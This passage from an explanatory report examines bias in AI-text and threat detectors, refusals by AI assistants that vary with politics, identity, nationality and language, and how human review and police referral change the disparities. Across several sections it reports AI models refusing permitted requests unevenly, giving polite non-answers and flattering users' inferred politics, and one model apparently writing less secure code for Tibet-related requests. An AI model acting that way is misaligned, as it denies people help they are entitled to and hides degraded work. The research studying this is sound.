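Later studies are more mixed. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), after Liang and colleagues published their results, Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, its recommended minimum. Turnitin sells a detector to schools, so it has an obvious interest in that finding.

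*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) tested three popular detectors on 72 abstracts of articles published by 2021, before ChatGPT. Half were by authors at institutions in English-speaking countries, whom the study counted as native speakers, a rough approximation. GPTZero flagged none of the abstracts. ZeroGPT wrongly flagged seven of the 36 abstracts by native speakers and five of the 36 by non-native speakers, while DetectGPT wrongly flagged ten and 13, respectively. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

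A gap did appear when Pratama had two AI models polish the abstracts. GPTZero labelled 25% of the polished abstracts by non-native speakers as entirely AI-written, compared with 11% of those by native speakers. The 144 texts compared included two polished versions of each abstract, so they provide less evidence than 144 independent texts would. AI had helped with the wording, so these were not ordinary false positives, but the label "entirely AI-written" was still wrong. Non-native speakers also have more reason to ask for such help.

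The largest study casts doubt on the idea that sounding like a native speaker protects a writer. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each in its original version and in one corrected by a native-speaking editor. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the company that supplied the manuscripts. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing affected the detectors differently:

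| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Each pair of manuscripts has the same author and topic, which avoids the main weakness of the 2023 comparison. However, the study has no manuscripts by native speakers, so it measures the effect of editing, not the gap between native and second-language writers. It shows that the choice of detector can matter far more than how polished the English is.

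The perplexity explanation may not apply in other languages. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable to a language model than those by native speakers, the reverse of the pattern in English. A detector that treats predictable text as suspicious could therefore favour second-language writers in Czech.

Some current commercial detectors rarely flag human writing at strict settings. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for GPTZero and another detector, Pangram, on application essays from before ChatGPT. But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts as flags. The 61% figure from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to today's best detectors, though a school that acts on every "mixed" verdict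 will accuse more innocent students.

These studies provide little evidence about threat detection, because predictable wording is not a sign of violence. A second-language writer might still trigger a threat detector by choosing too blunt a word or leaving out the phrase that would have marked a remark as a joke, but none of the studies tested for that.

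## Political speech and refusals that depend on who is asking

If a service bans more conservatives than liberals, it may be making more mistakes about conservatives, or more conservatives may be breaking its rules. Researchers can test for dialect bias by comparing how a system treats the same harmless sentence written in two dialects. A similar test rarely works for political bias in bans, because people's political views affect what they choose to post.

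### Unequal conduct on social networks

The best-known attempt to separate the two explanations is a study of Twitter published in Nature, which Mosleh (2024) summarises in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*. In October 2020, during the US presidential election, the researchers randomly chose 9,000 users who had shared election hashtags, half #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

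The researchers also checked which news sites each user had linked to in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites. Because fact-checkers may lean left, the researchers also had politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate the same sites. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group. MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation* reports that the Trump group also shared more links to low-quality sites when only Republicans rated them.

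Simulations then tested a neutral rule. Rand, one of the five researchers, explains in Jackson (2025), *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*, that such a rule would still suspend the Trump group at a much higher rate. As a simplified example, suppose every link to a low-quality site carries a 1% risk of suspension, whoever posts it. A user who posts 5 such links has a 4.9% chance of suspension, and a user who posts 20 has an 18.2% chance. The numbers of links are invented, but the neutral rule produces a gap almost as large as the real one.

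The study therefore shows that the 4.4 ratio is not by itself evidence of bias. Mosleh acknowledges that it doesn't show Twitter was unbiased either. The study also doesn't measure false positives, because the researchers did not check whether each suspension was correct. Suppose 18% of the Trump group and 4.2% of the Biden group broke Twitter's rules, and Twitter suspended all of them. The remaining suspensions would be mistakes, affecting about 2% of the innocent users in the Trump group and 0.3% in the Biden group. Differences in conduct would explain most of the gap in suspensions, yet innocent users in the Trump group would be about six times as likely to be suspended as those in the Biden group. The published rates are equally consistent with this scenario and with one in which Twitter made no mistakes.

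The researchers also found that political orientation was "not a unique predictor" of suspension, according to a chart that Iyer (2024) reproduces in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*. That makes open discrimination less likely. But political orientation and the sharing of low-quality news overlapped so much in this sample that a statistical model may not reliably separate their effects.

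### A rough check on precision

A later study of the same platform, by then called X, comes closer to measuring mistakes. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined Community Notes, a program in which users propose corrections to misleading posts. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. The researchers treated that agreement as a sign that the post really was misleading:

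| | Republican posts | Democratic posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed notes | about 131,100 | about 87,200 |
| Notes rated helpful | 13,658 | 5,911 |
| Share rated helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Notes not rated helpful | about 117,500 | about 81,300 |

A larger share of the notes on Republican posts won agreement, so those notes were, if anything, more precise. If hostility to Republicans had produced the extra notes, that share should have been smaller.

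However, Republican posts also received about 44% more notes that did not win agreement, although Democrats wrote more of the posts in the researchers' sample of X. A harmless Republican post was therefore probably more likely to attract an unfounded note than a harmless Democratic one. As with COMPAS, the group whose flags were more reliable may also have had the higher false positive rate. The comparison is rough because accurate notes on divisive subjects can also fail to win agreement. Only 13 of the 1,011 notes proposed on Joe Biden's posts were rated helpful, and it's unlikely that all the others were wrong. An unpublished note also does little harm to the person it targets.

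Community Notes partly addresses a common objection to this research, that experts' definition of misinformation is biased. Tucker and Sanderson, two of the scholars who replied to Jackson, point out that if the definition is biased, finding no bias in its enforcement is weak evidence that moderation is fair. AI companies face the same problem with terms such as "extremism". A classifier could apply a one-sided definition perfectly and have no false positives by the company's own standard. Similarly, under Meta's ban on the word "shaheed", some harmless Palestinian posts counted as correct detections.

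Enforcement can also be inaccurate without being partisan. Broniatowski found that Facebook removed vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine accounts. Facebook also seems to have removed some pro-vaccine content, which its vaccine misinformation policies were not meant to cover. Broniatowski attributes this to flawed enforcement, not political bias.

Differences in conduct are a less convincing explanation for a gap in threat flags than for a gap in misinformation penalties. Planning an attack is extremely rare, unlike sharing poor-quality news, so a company that flagged four times as many conservatives as liberals for violence could not defend the gap by citing research on misinformation.

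### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

Researchers can run matched comparisons on AI assistants by sending them similar requests from opposite political perspectives. OpenAI and Anthropic published such tests in late 2025.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One immigration question asks why the US funds "racist border militarization", and another describes the country as "being invaded". A version of GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias, including "political refusals", in which a model declines to engage with a political question without a valid reason under OpenAI's rules for its models.

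OpenAI calls such refusals rare but gives no rate, overall or for either side. Under its definition, a model that correctly followed a one-sided rule would not count as biased. In the test, charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did, but this result combines all five kinds of bias.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1 response in 1,000 were political, up to a tenth of those could be biased without the overall rate exceeding 0.01%.

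Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports how often AI models refused requests in a set of 1,350 pairs, such as requests for essays defending opposite parties' health policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of the requests, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 9%. xAI's Grok 4 refused almost none.

These rates don't show whether a model refused one side more often. A model that refused 5% of requests from each side would have the same overall rate as one that refused 10% from one side and none from the other. Anthropic's separate even-handedness score compares how helpful the two answers in a pair are, so it should be lower for the second model. Llama 4 scored 66%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and the other four models scored between 94% and 97%.

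Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. Anthropic checked some of the grades with other models, and GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet on even-handedness 92% of the time. The results differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Such polite non-answers are easy to miss, although they help the user no more than an open refusal would.

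The comparison between companies is also uneven, because Claude, Grok and Llama received their usual system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini received none. Claude's prompt included instructions to be even-handed. All the models are now more than a year old. The tests cover only the assistants' answers, so they provide no evidence about the classifiers that flag or ban users for their political views.

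Independent researchers have since asked people instead of models to judge political neutrality. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 participants, who judged AI answers to 200 questions taken from Reddit users. For every model except Grok, liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did. This is good evidence that the models' answers lean left, but it doesn't show that the models refuse some users more than others.

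### Refusing only one side

Overall refusal rates can hide very different behaviour. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, tested models on matched pairs of questions about international conflicts and counted how often a model refused one question in a pair but not the other:

| Model | Responses refused outright | Pairs with only one question refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 22.2% | 18.0% |
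| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 3.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first three models refused about equally often. But when GPT-OSS refused one question in a pair, it usually refused the other too, whereas Qwen often answered it. GPT-OSS's refusals therefore depend mostly on the subject, while Qwen's depend more on which version of the question a user asks. These figures don't show whether Qwen consistently favoured particular countries, since it may have refused only one question in some pairs by chance.

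A government's hostility to a group can produce a more consistent bias. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government bans. Western models almost always complied. The code itself was harmless, so the group's name triggered the refusals, not the users' conduct.

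CrowdStrike also found that DeepSeek-R1 normally wrote code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time, but this rose to 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek intended this, and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to comply with Chinese rules. Users can notice a refusal and go elsewhere, but they may never discover that a political detail made their code less secure.

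Models can also be more cautious about political subjects in general. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite abusive posts without the abuse. Since the task was to remove the harm, they counted every refusal as false. On average, political ideology's share of the refused texts was 1.36 times its share of all the texts. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 1.63 for nationality, but 0.81 for gender and sex.

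These ratios may partly reflect differences in how toxic the posts were, because the models were also more likely to refuse the more toxic ones. The ratios also show how refusals vary with the subject of a text, not with the politics of the person asking.

### Refusals that change with the user

A model can also respond differently to users who ask the same question. In 2024, Li, Chen and Saphra gave GPT-3.5 short biographies of imaginary users before making requests. The model was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information from users who were young, female or Asian American. It also tended to refuse to argue for political positions that the user would probably oppose. The football team a user supported also affected refusals, apparently because the model inferred the user's politics from it.

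Some of the requests deserved a refusal, so not all of these disparities involve false positives. The disparities still matter, because a rule against giving out dangerous information should apply equally to young women and older men. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so its particular biases are mainly of historical interest.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara used a similar method with ordinary factual questions, where a refusal is much harder to defend. They gave models biographies of users who differed in education, command of English and country of origin. Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when it received no biography. Such users would be worse off than second-language writers whose essays are mistaken for AI text, because the model may refuse them for who they are, however well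 they phrase the question.

Stated identities also affect how newer models respond to requests for jokes. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models for jokes told by a member of one group about a member of another, and then swapped the groups. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused jokes by a wealthy person about a poor one 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse. For jokes by a white person about a Black person, the gap ranged from 16.3 points for Claude to 43.8 points for GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Grok 4 had a gap of 25 points on race but at most 10 points on the other pairs among those with the largest gaps.

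The researchers regard this as penalising identity, but the context partly justifies it. Many of the requests asked for mockery, and a joke that attacks a poor person can do more harm than one that attacks a rich person. Swapping the groups also changes the joke's target, so most of the gap may come from protecting the target. To isolate the teller's effect, the researchers compared each request with one that named only the target. Claude's refusal rate for jokes about bisexual people was 20 percentage points higher when the request identified the teller as straight. However, the teller is a character in the request and may not be the user.

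Models also adapt the content of their political answers to the user. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), all six models moved much further right when told the asker was a conservative Republican than they moved left when told the asker was a progressive. Without such information, most of the models assumed the asker wanted a typical Democrat's answer. A test that doesn't identify the asker may therefore measure the model's guess about the tester as well as the model's own lean.

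A model's answer can change with a user's political vocabulary, even if the user doesn't state their politics. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, compared questions that were identical except for politically loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open models and 4.2% for three closed ones. These reversals are changes in the model's position, not refusals, but refusals could depend on vocabulary in the same way.

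### Nationality

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of how refusals vary with nationality and language. It covers 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones. The researchers wrote 576 requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's, in settings such as workplaces, markets and governments. None involved illegal or harmful means. Another 192 requests, such as ones for dark fiction, shifted no power but might trigger a refusal for other reasons.

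When prompts named no nationality, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without reducing anyone else's, 14.5% of requests to reduce another party's power, and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. The researchers then added the user's country to the system prompt and the other party's nationality to the request, and later swapped the two.

The differences were small but systematic. Swapping the US and its allies with China and its allies changed the average refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points for any type of request. The odds of a refusal were 17% lower when a user on China's side wanted to reduce the power of someone on the US side than in the reverse case. American and Chinese models both showed this tendency, contrary to the researchers' expectation.

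Swapping the nationalities of the user and the other party can also hide a disadvantage. Martorell and colleagues found that the models refused more requests of every type when either party came from China or one of its allies. Suppose a model refuses 20% of requests when neither party is Chinese, and one percentage point more for each party who is. It then refuses 21% of requests by Chinese users about Americans and 21% by Americans about Chinese people, so the swap shows no difference. But it also refuses 21% of requests by Chinese users about Brazilians, compared with 20% of the same requests by Americans.

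The countries aligned with China in the test are poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions than those aligned with the US, and the models may have reacted to any of these traits rather than to nationality itself. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, which many people now use. In a preliminary check on eight models, reasoning reduced refusals overall, but they have not yet measured its effect on the disparities.

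### Language, and why the direction reverses

Martorell and colleagues also translated the requests without nationalities into seven languages. Averaged across models, refusal rates in the eight languages differed by at most five percentage points for each type of request. Within a single model, the differences were much larger than chance would produce. They mostly cancelled out in the average because one model's ranking of the languages by refusal rate barely predicted another's.

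This doesn't help users much, because they usually talk to one assistant at a time. When the researchers weighted the models by their share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, the odds of refusing a request to take power were about 30% higher in Hindi and French than in English. Most of that gap came from GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounted for 40% of the weight.

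*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) reports a starker difference. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences about social groups, in English and in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused no prompts in either language.

Of GPT-5.2's 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. The researchers give refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person", but these are probably shares of all refusals, since they match 30, 20 and 15 out of 169 exactly. If each description appeared once in each of the study's 50 sentence templates, the model refused about 60%, 40% and 30% of the prompts about these groups.

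Zhang and colleagues call all of these false refusals because the prompts were neutral. That is debatable for a prompt such as "A Black person tends to...", which comes close to requesting a stereotype. Answering such prompts risks producing one. Swahili speakers received fewer refusals than English speakers, and on race and ethnicity, 51.2% of GPT-5.2's Swahili completions contained a stereotype, compared with 39.2% of its English ones.

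The contrast with *PowerBench* partly reflects what the users asked for. Across its models, requests to gain power at nobody's expense were refused most often in Swahili, but requests that shifted no power were refused least often in that language.

As with detectors, a lack of training data in a language can raise or lower refusal rates. GPT-5.2 may not have recognised Swahili words whose English equivalents would have made it cautious. Other models may have misread harmless requests or failed to engage with them, and *PowerBench* counts a failure to engage as a refusal. Which effect is stronger can vary with the model, its training and the request.

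Differences in training can matter even among languages with plenty of data. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, asked models to translate disturbing passages from Swiss court rulings, which is routine work for court staff. Two of the five models often refused:

| Language of the translation | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B |
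| --- | --- | --- |
| German | 1.9% | 6.6% |
| French | 13.6% | 8.2% |
| Italian | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| English | 5.4% | 4.4% |

Llama refused most often when writing in French, and GPT-OSS when writing in Italian. Because the passages were the same, the researchers attribute the pattern to uneven safety training rather than to the languages themselves. They repeated each request three times and found that about 27% of the variation in the models' behaviour was random. A user who gets a refusal in French and an answer in German may therefore be seeing either bias or chance, and would have to repeat the requests to find out which.

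## How human review and police referral change the disparity

Unlike most refusals, bans and police referrals at companies such as OpenAI usually follow human review. Reviewers may catch most of a detector's mistakes and still widen the relative gap between groups.

### How errors multiply from stage to stage

In the hypothetical service with 900,000 users in group A and 100,000 in group B, the detector wrongly flagged about 900 people in A and 200 in B. An innocent member of B therefore ran twice the risk of a false flag. Suppose reviewers read every flag, refer anyone they consider dangerous to the police and dismiss the rest. The result depends on how many of the false flags they recognise in each group:

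| False flags that reviewers dismiss | Wrongful referrals, A | Wrongful referrals, B | Per 100,000 harmless users, A | Per 100,000 harmless users, B | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 900 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 98% in A, 95% in B | 18 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 98% in both | 18 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 98% in A, 99% in B | 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Dismissal rates of 98% and 95% look almost equally good. But the reviewers let through 2% of the mistakes in A and 5% in B, and the ratio depends on those smaller numbers:

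ratio after review = ratio before review × (5% / 2%) = 2 × 2.5 = 5

Reviewers who are equally good at spotting mistakes about both groups leave the ratio at 2. To close the gap, they have to be better at spotting mistakes about B than about A, for example because they know B's language well. Later stages multiply the ratio again. If the police arrested wrongly referred members of B twice as often as those of A, the ratio would rise from 5 to 10.

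Even with the ratio of 5, review leaves innocent members of B far better off, cutting their risk from 200 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000. The relative gap still matters because the remaining mistakes send police to people's homes.

A company that tracks only the overall accuracy of its referrals could easily overlook this gap. If the reviewers refer to the police all 90 real threats that the detector caught, 76% of all referrals are correct, but the share is 82% for group A and 47% for group B.

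### Whether reviewers correct the detector's mistakes

No AI company seems to have published how often its reviewers dismiss false flags in different languages or dialects. Research on other kinds of review gives mixed results.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child neglect and staff decide which ones to investigate. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated. Staff decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, staff said they weighed the whole situation and allowed for the algorithm's limitations. However, the county never meant the algorithm to decide alone, and the study compared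 investigation rates without measuring how often staff were wrong to investigate.

Human review can also widen a disparity, as it did in Kentucky bail decisions. A 2011 law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could override it. Albright (2019) found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* that judges overrode the default more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores.

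Threat assessment in schools is closer to what OpenAI's reviewers do. Cornell, Maeng and colleagues (2018), in *Racial/Ethnic Parity in Disciplinary Consequences Using Student Threat Assessment*, studied 1,836 students whom teams in Virginia schools had assessed after a reported threat. Black, Hispanic and white students did not differ significantly in how often they faced suspension, a transfer to another school or legal action. That is a good result for trained teams with a set procedure, but the study included only students who had already come to a team's attention. If schools had reported harmless Black students twice as often as harmless white students, equal treatment after the report would have preserved that ratio, as in the third row of the table.

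These results may mean that reviewers help when they have information the detector lacks, as the Allegheny staff did. Crowdworkers who learned that a tweet was probably in African American English (AAE) were less likely to call it offensive, although the instructions had nudged them toward that answer. BSR, by contrast, suspected that Meta had sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Such reviewers can't correct a classifier's errors on that dialect, and the flag may make them more suspicious of the post.

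Reviewers also need time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in ChatGPT conversations. A backlog can protect innocent users from being referred, but a hurried reviewer is less likely to notice that an apparent threat is a song lyric or a figure of speech.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

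OpenAI changed its referrals after a missed threat rather than a false positive. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to the Canadian government. In June 2025, an automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account and a person reviewed it. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar then used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name.

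OpenAI's staff had disagreed about what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian police, according to *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026). In a lawsuit filed in California in September 2026, British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that the company's leaders rejected it, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested that claim. If it is true, there was another stage after human review, in which managers could overrule the people who had read the messages.

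Victims and their families have also sued in California. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of their claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. It is challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

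OpenAI had already adopted its more flexible referral criteria by the time of O'Leary's letter, which said the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today. OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed, so outsiders can't compare referrals before and after the change.

The existing detector caught the account in June 2025, so a more sensitive one would not have helped. The failures came later, when OpenAI decided not to refer the account and was slow to find the second one. O'Leary nevertheless also promised to reassess the detection thresholds for violence periodically. If OpenAI lowers them, it will flag more harmless users.

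### How pressure lowers the threshold

A simple model of the decision shows why a missed attack leads to more referrals. Let p be the probability, in a reviewer's estimation, that a user will attack someone. A company that wants to minimise its expected costs should refer the user if

p > cost of a false referral / (cost of a false referral + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack costs the company nine times as much as a false referral, the company should refer users whose estimated risk is above 10%. If lawsuits and public anger raise the ratio to 99 to 1, the threshold falls to 1%.

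These are costs to the company, and they may be very different from the harm to everyone else. A wrongly referred user bears most of the harm and is unlikely to win damages on the scale of a mass-shooting lawsuit. Giansante makes the opposite complaint, that before the shooting companies faced no consequences for staying silent and so had an incentive to do nothing. Both complaints can be right, since the lawsuits make silence more expensive for companies but not mistaken referrals.

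Suppose that the company in the two-group example tells its reviewers to refer people when in doubt. They now dismiss only 90% of the false flags in group A and 85% in group B:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful referrals, A | 18 | 90 |
| Wrongful referrals, B | 10 | 30 |
| Per 100,000 harmless users, A | 2 | 10 |
| Per 100,000 harmless users, B | 10 | 30 |
| Ratio | 5 | 3 |

The ratio improves, but group B is worse off. Its extra risk compared with A grows from 8 to 20 people per 100,000, and the company refers 92 more innocent people in total. If reviewers missed 10 of the 90 real threats under the old instructions and catch them all under the new ones, the company makes about nine more wrongful referrals for each additional threat caught. Many people would accept that if a referral meant a polite visit from an officer, but they might not if it meant a night in a cell,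 like the one the girl in Tennessee spent over a joke.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to Osman (2026), *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. OpenAI did not confirm that it would apply its new standards retroactively, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Such a review might find another planned attack, but a user who wrote something alarming eleven months ago and has harmed nobody since is, on average, less likely to be dangerous than one who wrote the same thing yesterday.

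Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that, under OpenAI's newest safeguards, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat that shows signs of a fixation on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Requiring several incidents protects most users from a single mistake, but it can also magnify a disparity. If harmless chats by members of B are twice as likely as those by members of A to trigger a false ending, and the mistakes are independent, three false endings in three chats are eight times as likely for B as for A. If a person's usual way of writing causes the mistakes, they are not independent, and a few people will trigger the system repeatedly.

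### Arguments for and against a duty to report

Canada has no law requiring AI companies to report dangerous users, and Giansante argues that it should have one. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorism, and health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat, so it is odd to let AI companies decide for themselves whether to report. An early report can also reach the police while there is time to talk to the person or remove a weapon. British Columbia states in its lawsuit that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting. Nobody can know that, but only the company had both the messages and the option of making the call.

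Takáts (2011) argues in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that heavy fines for failing to report can make banks report so many harmless transactions that the reports stop being useful. An AI company could respond to a reporting duty in the same way, which would give the police more referrals to read and less reason to trust each one. If reviewers understood one group's language less well, that group would probably make up a disproportionate share of the doubtful cases.

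Civil-liberties objections to police referral apply whatever the error rate. Geist (2026) argues in *Everything All At Once* that compulsory reporting of private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage corporate surveillance. People also tell chatbots things they would tell no one else, and some might stop if they expected to be reported to the police, possibly including people seeking help for violent thoughts.

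Bill C-34, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2026, takes the transparency approach that Geist prefers. Companies would have to publish any criteria they have for notifying the police, along with the number of notifications and the circumstances. The bill contains no duty to report, but a later review would consider whether to add one. The proposed regulator could issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers.

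Even without a duty to report, the bill might increase referrals. JCCF's *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article from a Canadian civil-liberties group, predicts that vague obligations and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor conversations and disclose more of them to the police. The bill also provides for a less drastic response. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. A false positive at that point would annoy and perhaps insult the user, but it would not lead to an arrest.

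In late September, the bill was still before Parliament. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) quotes law professor Robert Diab, who expects the bill to pass and thinks it will be enough when combined with existing criminal offences. British Columbia's attorney general wants changes to the Criminal Code as well.

### Referral counts and the missing data

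OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It announced the figure on 30 October but did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If it had 500 million, 200 referrals would affect 1 in 2.5 million. Even if every referral were a mistake, a harmless user's risk in that quarter would be far lower than in the two-group example.

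OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators had less context than OpenAI's reviewers and were less able to correct a misreading.

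Anthropic does not seem to have published a comparable count, but news reports have made two of its referrals public. In August 2026, a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* summarises the San Francisco Standard's reporting that the company banned him and told the police, and that he later said he had been joking. By early September, the police had not arrested him. The Florida woman whom Anthropic reported about six weeks later faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Anthropic could hardly have ignored either message, and two cases are too few to show whether it treats groups differently.

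OpenAI's 200 referrals would be enough to reveal a large disparity, if the company published a breakdown. A group with 10% of the users should account for about 20 of them if everyone has the same chance of a referral, and 30 or more would be hard to explain by luck. For a group with 1% of the users, the expected number is two, and it would take about six to raise the same suspicion. Even then, the excess might consist of real threats. To judge discrimination, researchers would need several figures that neither company has published:

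| Missing figure | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| Users by language, country or other group | How large a group's share of referrals should be if everyone faced the same risk |
| False flags and dismissals at each stage, by group | Whether reviewers narrow or widen the detector's disparity |
| Referrals by group and by receiving agency | Who bears the most serious consequences |
| What the police found in each case | Roughly how many referrals were mistaken |
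| Appeals and reversed bans, by group | Where the company has admitted mistakes |

Police findings are an imperfect check. A referred user who never attacks anyone may have been harmless, or the police may have prevented the attack.

Counts of successful appeals can mislead even more. Suppose the company in the example banned all 1,100 wrongly flagged users. If 20% of those in group A and 10% of those in group B appealed successfully, the company would reverse 180 bans in A and 20 in B. That is 20 reversals per 100,000 users in each group, although wrongful bans were twice as common in B. B's members might appeal successfully less often if they are less comfortable writing to the company in its main language. Anthropic has not published a breakdown by group of its 42,000 reversed bans. The headline figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover government requests for data and reports of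 child sexual abuse material, but not appeals or violence referrals.

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The company has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing referrals by country, language or religion. Bill C-34 would require reporting the number of notifications, but not a breakdown by group. OpenAI may not know its users' religion or race, but it can tell what language they write in, so it could at least publish the numbers of flags, dismissals and referrals by language.

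## When unequal refusals and bans are unlawful discrimination

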